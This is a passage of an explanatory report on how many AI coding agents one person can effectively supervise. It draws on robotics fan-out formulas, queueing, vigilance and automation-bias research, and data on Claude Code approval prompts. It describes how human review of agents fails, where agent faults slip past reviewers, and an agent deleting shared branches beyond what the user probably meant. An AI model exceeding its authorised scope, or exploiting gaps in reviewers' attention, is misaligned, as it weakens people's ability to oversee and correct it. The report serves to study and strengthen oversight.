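The strongest evidence that these limits can be stretched comes from experts, who group several items into one familiar unit, a technique called chunking. Someone who has learned a picture for every possible group of ten binary digits can remember one picture where a beginner has to remember ten digits. Chunking let the memory champion in the table recall 1,467 digits, about 200 times the usual seven. But the champion took them in at only 4.9 bits a second, which is not unusually fast.

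Experts can also get through familiar material faster because they predict it better. Lynn and colleagues express the average information that a person perceives as

perceived information = entropy of the source + error in the person's expectations

The second term is zero only when the person's expectations are exactly right. Suppose a particular line has a one in two chance of coming next, given the code around it. An engineer who knows the project expects it with that probability and perceives 1 bit, while a newcomer who gives it a one in 32 chance perceives 5 bits. If both process 10 bits a second, the engineer needs a tenth of a second for the line and the newcomer needs half a second, so the engineer covers five times as much code at the same bit rate.

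This advantage depends on regular material. Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. William Chase and Herbert Simon found a similar effect in chess in the 1970s. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters could reconstruct far more of it than beginners, but they lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. An engineer reviewing an agent's work will probably read a standard login routine quickly and slow down at an unusual solution. A fault is more dangerous in a routine that looks standard, because the engineer has little reason to read it closely.

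Even a large gain from expertise might only be enough for one agent. If the engineer read everything five times as fast as an ordinary reader, which is a generous assumption, they would cover 1,190 words a minute, barely enough to keep up with the agent that writes 2,250 words a minute and spends half its time waiting for tools. With a second such agent, nearly half of the text would go unread.

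## How many machines one person can supervise

People who run several robots or drones give each one a task, leave it alone for a while, and come back when it needs them. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can look after in this way the fan-out, and they have a formula for it.

### Supervising and operating

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, used the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automated system and checks on it, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his account in five stages. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the system by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. After intervening, the supervisor may give new instructions, and uses the lessons from one job to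 plan the next.

A pilot supervises an aircraft, instead of operating it by hand, when they enter a route into the autopilot and watch the instruments. Steering takes continuous attention, so one person can supervise more vehicles than they can operate. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that people in earlier simulations controlled between one and twelve drones, depending partly on how automated the drones were.

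Levels of automation describe how decisions are divided between the person and the machine. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, which is how an approval prompt works. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. This difference matters a great deal to someone supervising many machines, because a level 5 machine stops whenever its supervisor is busy, while a level 6 machine carries on.

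### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* explains fan-out using a very simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the user needs to get it going properly again.

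Suppose an agent runs for 12 minutes alone and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 15 minutes and takes up 3 ÷ 15 = 20% of the person's time, so the person has time for five such agents. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

For this agent, 12/3 + 1 = 5. The 1 is the agent that has the person's attention while the other four run.

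The person might instead spend the spare time on something else. Olsen and Goodrich describe a test in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot, and completed many more sums when the robot was more autonomous. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) note a trend towards using the free time to manage more robots.

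A longer neglect time raises the fan-out but doesn't always increase the amount of work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the agent above ran at half speed, it could run for 24 minutes without attention, and the fan-out would rise to nine. But nine slow agents would finish only as much work as five fast ones, because the person could still start only one new stretch of work every three minutes.

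Better instructions can also reduce the number of robots one person can supervise. A robot that accepted orders in formal logic might run alone for much longer, but the user could spend so long writing the orders that the fan-out fell.

### Adding waiting time

The formula assumes perfect timing, with each agent needing attention just as the person finishes with another. In practice, a machine may have to wait because its supervisor is busy, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

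fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agent waits three minutes in each cycle, the result is 12/6 + 1 = 3.

This version counts waiting as if it occupied the person, which it often doesn't. Three agents with 18-minute cycles would occupy the person for only nine minutes in every 18. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of the exact number of vehicles a person could control.

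Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Without any waiting, five of these agents would keep the person busy all the time, four would take 80% of it and three would take 60%. Staying under 70% therefore also limits the person to three agents.

### Queues for one reviewer

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can review 120 actions an hour. The earlier coverage calculation suggested that this person could fully cover two agents that each take 60 actions an hour, but it did not account for how long an action would wait for review.

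The simplest queueing model gives the average time a case spends in the system, including the review itself:

average time = 1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can clear per hour − cases arriving per hour)

At 60 arrivals an hour, this is 1/60 of an hour, or one minute. The table shows how the delay grows.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
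|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 84 | 70% | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2.3 |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 118.8 | 99% | 50 minutes | 99 |

Arrivals rise by only a tenth between the last two rows, but the delay becomes ten times as long. Cases arrive in bursts, and a reviewer cannot use a quiet minute to review cases that haven't arrived. A busier reviewer also has fewer gaps for clearing the last burst. At 120 arrivals an hour, the backlog has no stable size and tends to keep growing. Two agents would therefore be too many if their actions arrived at random and kept coming regardless of the backlog.

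The model assumes a single reviewer who takes cases in order, without pausing or speeding up. Cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, and review times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the average delay at 118.8 arrivals per hour would fall to about 25 minutes. The figures are long-run averages, so a reviewer who started each day with an empty queue would usually finish work before the delay reached 50 minutes.

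Real supervisors may also face several kinds of case at once. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. A single average handling time would represent this work poorly.

Agents that stop for approval behave differently, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. The queue can never be longer than the number of agents, but agents sit idle while they wait. For example, five agents might each run for an average of 12 minutes and then need an average of 3 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random. The standard formula for a fixed group of machines with one attendant gives an average wait of about 3.7 minutes per cycle, close to the three minutes assumed earlier. At a typical moment, about three agents are running, one is waiting,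 and the person is either attending to another or free. With three agents, the average wait falls to 1.4 minutes.

### What happened with drones and robots

Cummings and Mitchell tested their idea on 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones that had to hit a series of targets on time. The drones flew their routes on their own, and the person changed plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a commander. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

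Each participant had one of four levels of software support, with three people at each level. The lowest level was a table of times, and the second showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. The third also highlighted busy periods and suggested changes. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Drones spent more time waiting because the person hadn't realised they needed help than because they were in a queue. These unnoticed needs accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the harder session's waiting times into their formula, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of software support. The 36% drop was at the highest level, where the software did the most.

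More help from the software didn't always make the work easier. People with the active version became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, which the software kept suggesting they change, and lost track of the drones. They then faced long queues when several drones needed new plans at once.

Cummings and Mitchell say that having only three people per level limits how far the results generalise. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment could not directly test what happens when someone gets a fifth.

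Another way to find the limit is to add machines until performance stops improving. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* measured how many robots a person could operate, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in their simulated search task levelled off at about eight robots. The 2014 paper also found that some tasks have no such plateau. An extra robot may take no extra attention if a person can steer the whole swarm as one.

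Estimates for a single robot can be much lower. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot in a search-and-rescue exercise while also solving puzzles. The estimated fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By the formula, the robot took about 43% of the person's time when it could plan and 60% when it could not.

Supervising several machines at once can save a lot of time with a modest drop in quality. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a person gave occasional guidance to robots working among cluttered objects, one robot at a time or four at once. With a limit of five minutes per scene, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one at a time, but only up to 25 in groups of four. The robots in groups waited 15 seconds for the person on average, took slightly longer to plan, and succeeded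 somewhat less often.

### Switching between machines

Someone who turns from one machine to another can't help the second until they remember what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation and count it as part of interaction time. They couldn't measure it separately, because mouse clicks showed when a person selected a drone but not when they had understood its situation.

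Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, since the person has to keep more of them in mind. Assuming a fixed interaction time therefore overestimates fan-out. Suppose the agent that runs for 12 minutes needs 3 minutes of attention when it is the only one, plus 15 seconds for every other agent. With four agents, each interaction takes 3.75 minutes and the formula gives a limit of 4.2 agents. With five, each interaction takes 4 minutes and the limit is only four.

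The same problem appears with coding agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several sessions at once. One said that after concentrating on the details in one window, they could not remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Half kept text files of decisions and results so they could resume a session later. Among 16 other people, most of them newer to running agents in parallel, 14 found switching mentally taxing and 15 had trouble working out why their agents had made particular decisions.

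Interruptions by agents can also fill a developer's day. Developers in the interviews often started a second session while waiting for the first. One who ran five or six sessions said they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it.

### How many coding agents people run

Eight of the 14 people whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three sessions at once. The most they ran at once ranged from three to eight, although one person also described sending small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

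Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed 30 days of Claude Code data. At their peak, 84% of users had one or two sessions active, 11.4% had three and 4.7% had four or more. Even users who reached the higher numbers spent over 80% of their active time with a single session running. The data exclude helper agents that a session started by itself.

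*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in January 2026 among seven technical staff at its publisher, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents while working with Claude Code, and the seventh averaged at least 2.32. That person also had the largest estimated time saving, but METR warns that it cannot establish cause and that some of the extra tasks may have had little value.

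These counts of what people do don't establish a limit. Someone may run one agent because they have only one suitable task, or because a second would cost too much. Habits also change quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long any one task takes.

The OpenAI researchers who run sixteen or more agents far exceed these numbers. With three minutes of attention per cycle, a fan-out of sixteen requires a neglect time of 45 minutes, and very few stretches of work in Claude Code lasted that long at the start of the year. These researchers presumably give their agents much longer jobs than most people do, spend less than three minutes per cycle, or leave some agents waiting.

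Better tools can raise the number of agents one person can supervise. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that planned which tasks could run together, summarised each session and flagged agents that needed an answer. Their 16 participants each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs, once with the dashboard and once without. With it, they used on average 3.25 agents at peak instead of 2.31 and finished 5.69 jobs instead of 4.19. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for noticing when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19.

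Participants' sense of control, however, did not change significantly (it rose from 3.94 to 4.31), and neither did their ratings of how well their interventions had redirected the agents. The tasks also left out much of a developer's usual work, since nobody had to review or merge the code. The experiment shows that a dashboard can help people keep more agents busy, but it does not show that they can check more agents' work.

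In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, most said that agents reduced their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. This may explain why the workload is hard to judge from output alone.

### How far the robot results carry over

The basic structure carries over well to coding agents. An agent alternates between working alone and needing a person, and it waits if the person is busy or hasn't noticed. The developers in the interviews sometimes found that an agent had been waiting on a question they had missed, just as the drone supervisors left aircraft circling.

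A robot that has stopped at a tree obviously needs help, but an agent's need for attention is often harder to see. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that looks effective because it is closing in on its target quickly, but is heading into a dead end. A coding agent that has misread its goal can look effective in the same way. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on four signs that a session needed them: it finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unusually long. An agent working steadily on the wrong task may show none of these until it finishes.

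This makes neglect time easy to overestimate. Suppose an agent goes wrong after four minutes but keeps working until minute 12. Its real neglect time is four minutes, and the fan-out is 4/3 + 1 = 2.3. A supervisor who measures the time until the agent stops will calculate 12/3 + 1 = 5.

Interaction time is easy to underestimate for a similar reason. Three minutes may be enough to answer a question or set a new task, but not to check what the agent has done. At the reading and writing speeds used earlier, a person would need about 57 minutes to read what the agent writes in 12 minutes, even if the agent spent half of those 12 minutes waiting for tools. The fan-out would then be 12/57 + 1, or about 1.2, instead of five.

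The formula also assumes that the machines are alike and independent. But coding agents often work on the same project, and two may change the same file. Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that their agents would not change each other's output. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

Coding agents are easier to supervise than drones in one respect. A drone that waits for instructions may miss its target or fly into danger, but a coding agent that pauses to ask a question usually wastes only time. A developer can therefore leave an agent waiting longer than a drone supervisor can leave a drone, provided the agent actually pauses.

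Developers also try to reduce how much attention each agent needs. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents, then studied public discussions on Reddit. They found that developers put more effort into planning, handed parts of the supervision to other agents, and saved instructions they had to repeat. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a course page for Claude Code users, advises that controls must come from settings that every session shares, because more sessions produce more output. These methods let one person run more agents by having software do some of the checking, so a higher fan-out may come with lower coverage.

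## Why attentive people miss rare faults

When software does some of the checking, fewer faults are left for a person to find, and people are bad at finding rare things. Four separate effects contribute. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer a person watches. The low-prevalence effect is a rise in the share of targets people miss when targets are rare. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. All four make people less likely to detect a fault, but they arise under different conditions, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

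### The clock test

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why air force radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators worked eight-hour shifts, and according to Noyes, Mackworth noticed that they missed many targets after a fairly short time.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved around a blank circle in equal steps, one every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. The pointer moved about 1,200 times in all, so roughly 1% of its movements were skips. In Mackworth's published results, people missed about 15% of the skips in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and about a quarter in each later half-hour.

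A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. It came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and they then caught many more skips. But people did no better when told to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the telephone call as an interruption, like the break, and report that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

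### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who starts missing faults may have become worse at telling faults from harmless actions, or more reluctant to report faults. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each action seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one with a higher average for faulty actions.

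Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer reports a fault. The hit rate is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer reports, which is the detection probability used earlier. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they report. Sensitivity follows from these two rates:

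*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The criterion is −*z*(false-alarm rate), measured upwards from the average harmless action.

Suppose a fresh reviewer has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Later the hit rate falls to 50%. The false-alarm rate shows what has changed:

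| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% | 2 | 1 |
| With a stricter criterion | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 2 |
| With lower sensitivity | 50% | 16% | 1 | 1 |

A stricter criterion can be sensible. With ten faults in 1,000 actions, the fresh reviewer catches about eight and raises nearly 160 false alarms, while the strict reviewer catches five and raises about 23. The strict reviewer makes far fewer mistakes overall, but that matters less if one of the extra missed faults deletes a database.

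Klein and Feltmate recount that in 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people keeping watch became more reluctant to report a signal over time. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found instead that people's sensitivity fell, meaning they became less able to tell signals from other events. Psychologists have argued since then about which change explains the vigilance decrement. Raja Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A reviewer judging an action every second and a half against a remembered instruction would be doing this kind of task.

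A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues objected that many modern tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. When people become stricter on such tasks, only their hit rate can fall, so the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. In their experiment, people looked for the names of four-legged animals, and one group also saw occasional names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to just these two kinds of animal, they found that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not changed.

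Lapses of attention further complicate the measurement. If the fresh reviewer looked away 40% of the time, the hit rate would fall to about 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 10%. The formula would give a *d*′ of 1.3 and a criterion of 1.3, even though neither value changed while the reviewer was looking. One reanalysis of a large experiment attributed an apparent loss of sensitivity to such lapses. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but reject the claim that real losses never occur.

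### Rare targets in plain view

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments from the searches that radiologists and baggage screeners make. The skips in Mackworth's experiment disappeared at once, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on. An agent's log also stays in view, so auditing it is more like screening baggage than monitoring radar.

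In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the study missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a target. The effect size was 1.8, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects, was too small to distinguish from zero.

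In a leading model, people also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. They may get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images and attributed misses of rare targets mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, the lapses that complicate vigilance research help explain these misses too.

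Immediate feedback makes the criterion shift larger, probably because most of it confirms that people were right to report nothing. Without feedback, people sorting items one at a time sometimes do the opposite and start counting milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. A reviewer of agents might shift in either direction. When an approved command runs without an error, the approval looks correct, but a reviewer who never learns the outcomes might start objecting to trivial matters.

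The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. Most of the experiments used target rates between 2% and 5%, which is higher than in breast screening, where only three or four cancers are found per 1,000 women. A reliable agent's faults may be even rarer than that.

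### Machines that usually work

Automation complacency appears when people have other work to do. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any problems the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another.

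After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected about a third of its failures, while the other group detected about four fifths. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very well under both conditions. It seems that they could see the failures but, when they had other tasks, gave their attention to the work that appeared to need it. A developer who runs three coding agents while also writing some code is in a similar position.

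Automation bias concerns how people use a machine's advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that was usually right, and the other half had only the flight instruments.

When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Missing an event because the aid did not flag it is called an error of omission. Students also made errors of commission, which means they acted on wrong advice. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it more often than not, even though the instruments contradicted it.

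A reviewer makes an error of omission when an automated check does not flag an agent's command to delete the backups and the reviewer therefore approves it. A reviewer makes an error of commission when they delete a needed file because the check wrongly reported it as malicious. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

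### Experience and accountability

Experience gives little protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, finds both effects in novices and experts. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the low-prevalence studies.

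Experts may still resist bad advice better than novices, though it misleads them too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from about 82% to about 45% among the most experienced.

Experience can even make omissions more likely, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found with airline pilots in *Automation bias* (1998). In the same experiment, telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they used the automation, were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

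Mosier and colleagues found the link between feeling accountable and checking more only when they compared the pilots afterwards, so careful pilots may have been more likely to feel accountable in the first place. A company that makes reviewers sign every approval therefore can't assume that signing will make them check more. It also can't rely entirely on what reviewers say later, because some pilots "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that were never there.

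### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is the classic account of the monitor's position. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do the parts they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge cited the vigilance experiments as evidence that even a motivated person cannot watch for long when very little happens.

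Taking over from the machine requires skill and recent knowledge of what it has been doing, and an operator who only watches loses both. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Mica Endsley explains the loss of recent knowledge through situation awareness, which she defines as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with an automated adviser that later failed. Under full automation, people understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions after the failure, though their perception of the basic facts did not suffer in the same way. The problem was smaller when people kept part of the decision-making.

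Someone approving an agent's fiftieth action might know which file the agent is editing but not why. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant" from code they had to review and found even simple problems hard to fix.

Recent research on AI tools offers some evidence that skills can decline too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

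In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the biggest gap on questions about finding errors. The trial tested people learning a new skill, so it does not show that experts forget skills they already have. But it raises a problem for oversight, because junior developers are supposed to become reviewers later in their careers.

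### Remedies

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the fall in detection. Rotating reviewers between tasks may also help, but experiments on rest do not show whether reviewers recover when they switch from one agent's log to another's. Rest also may not change a reviewer's expectation of finding nothing.

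The low-prevalence effect is harder to treat, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback into long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they had loosened people's criterion for reporting a target.

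Airports use a related method called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether they spotted them. These seeded targets make threats seem more common and let airports measure how many the screener finds. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image, so seeding is not always the best use of time.

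If one in 1,000 of an agent's real actions were faulty, raising the fault rate to 10% by planting fake faults would require about 110 of them for every 1,000 real actions, and the reviewer would spend about a tenth of their time on them. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to tell them apart. The software would also have to stop a planted command from running if the reviewer mistakenly approved it.

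Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets made people faster and more accurate at finding the rare ones, though rarity had a stronger influence than reward. Caruso and colleagues report that exaggerated feedback about missed cancers even reversed the usual criterion shift in a mammography task. An employer would have to mislead its reviewers to use that method, and the method would probably stop working once they found out.

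To counter automation bias, software can make people commit to a judgement before it shows them the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing" designs, including this one, with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people least liked the ones that reduced it most. Asking for a judgement first suits questions with short answers, such as whether to refund a customer. For a long code change, the reviewer would have to work out a solution before seeing the agent's, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

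### Detection as agents become more reliable

The formula for corrected faults treated detection probability as a fixed number, but it probably falls as faults become rarer. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of a reviewer's mistakes:

criterion = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *k*)]

Here *p* is the share of actions that are faulty, *k* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose *d*′ stays at 2 and *k* is 99. With one fault in 100 actions, the best criterion is 1, which gives the fresh reviewer's hit rate of 84%. The table shows what happens as the agent improves, for 100,000 actions at 30 seconds each.

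| Fault rate | Hit rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | Review time per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 841 | 159 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 44 | 56 | 19 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 | 9 | about 870 hours |

The reviewer in this table never gets tired or distracted, but still misses a larger share of faults as they become rarer, because catching each additional fault would mean raising more false alarms. Real people generally adjust their criterion less than the formula prescribes, so their hit rate may fall more slowly, but lapses and complacency would lower it further.

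Sensitivity may also fall below 2, because better agents and automated checks are likely to remove the obvious faults first and leave the subtle ones for the reviewer. If *d*′ dropped to 1 when the fault rate reached one in 1,000, the same formula would give a hit rate of 3.5%.

A more reliable agent still leaves fewer faults undetected. The number missed falls from 159 to 9 in the table, so a company would be wrong to prefer the worse agent because reviewers catch more of its faults. But a company whose reviewers caught 84% of an early agent's faults could not safely assume the same rate for a later one. With one real fault in 10,000 actions, it would also have too few cases to measure the new rate unless it planted some.

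## Approval prompts and habitual consent

Until August 2026, Claude Code started by default in Manual mode, which showed an approval prompt before every file edit and command. The user could approve the action, reject it, or approve it and skip future prompts for similar commands. The repair job produced only three prompts, but a full day's work can produce hundreds.

### What the reviewer has to know

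A prompt to approve an edit shows the old lines next to the new ones, but a prompt to approve a command shows only the command, so the reviewer has to work out what it will do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in the current folder and all its subfolders. A reviewer who understands the command still has to know whether any of those files matter.

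Anthropic relied on prompts in Claude Code because the typical user is a developer who can read such commands. It did not expect the same of users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user shares.

Even a fluent reader may not have enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 80 of them the user had switched off prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files (a few reports involved both).

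The reviewer must also judge whether the user asked for the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and a reviewer could not tell from the command alone.

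### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

They may well do so, but the approval rate alone cannot prove it. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 prompts ask for something dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses nine of the ten, along with 291 harmless actions that they did not want. An inattentive reviewer refuses 300 prompts at random, which on average include 0.3 of the dangerous ones. Both reviewers approve exactly 97%. In general,

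share approved = 1 − *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* is the detection probability, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. When *p* is tiny, *d* hardly affects the result. A 97% approval rate would prove that dangerous actions were getting through only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous.

The contrast with plans is suggestive because it shows that users are willing to turn Claude Code down. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a detail, and they have fewer such reasons to reject a command that runs the tests. So even careful reviewers would probably reject more plans than commands.

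The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of people who still used prompts may also have changed.

Users' settings give more direct evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

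### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

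The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which replaces the prompts with an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that Auto mode allowed.

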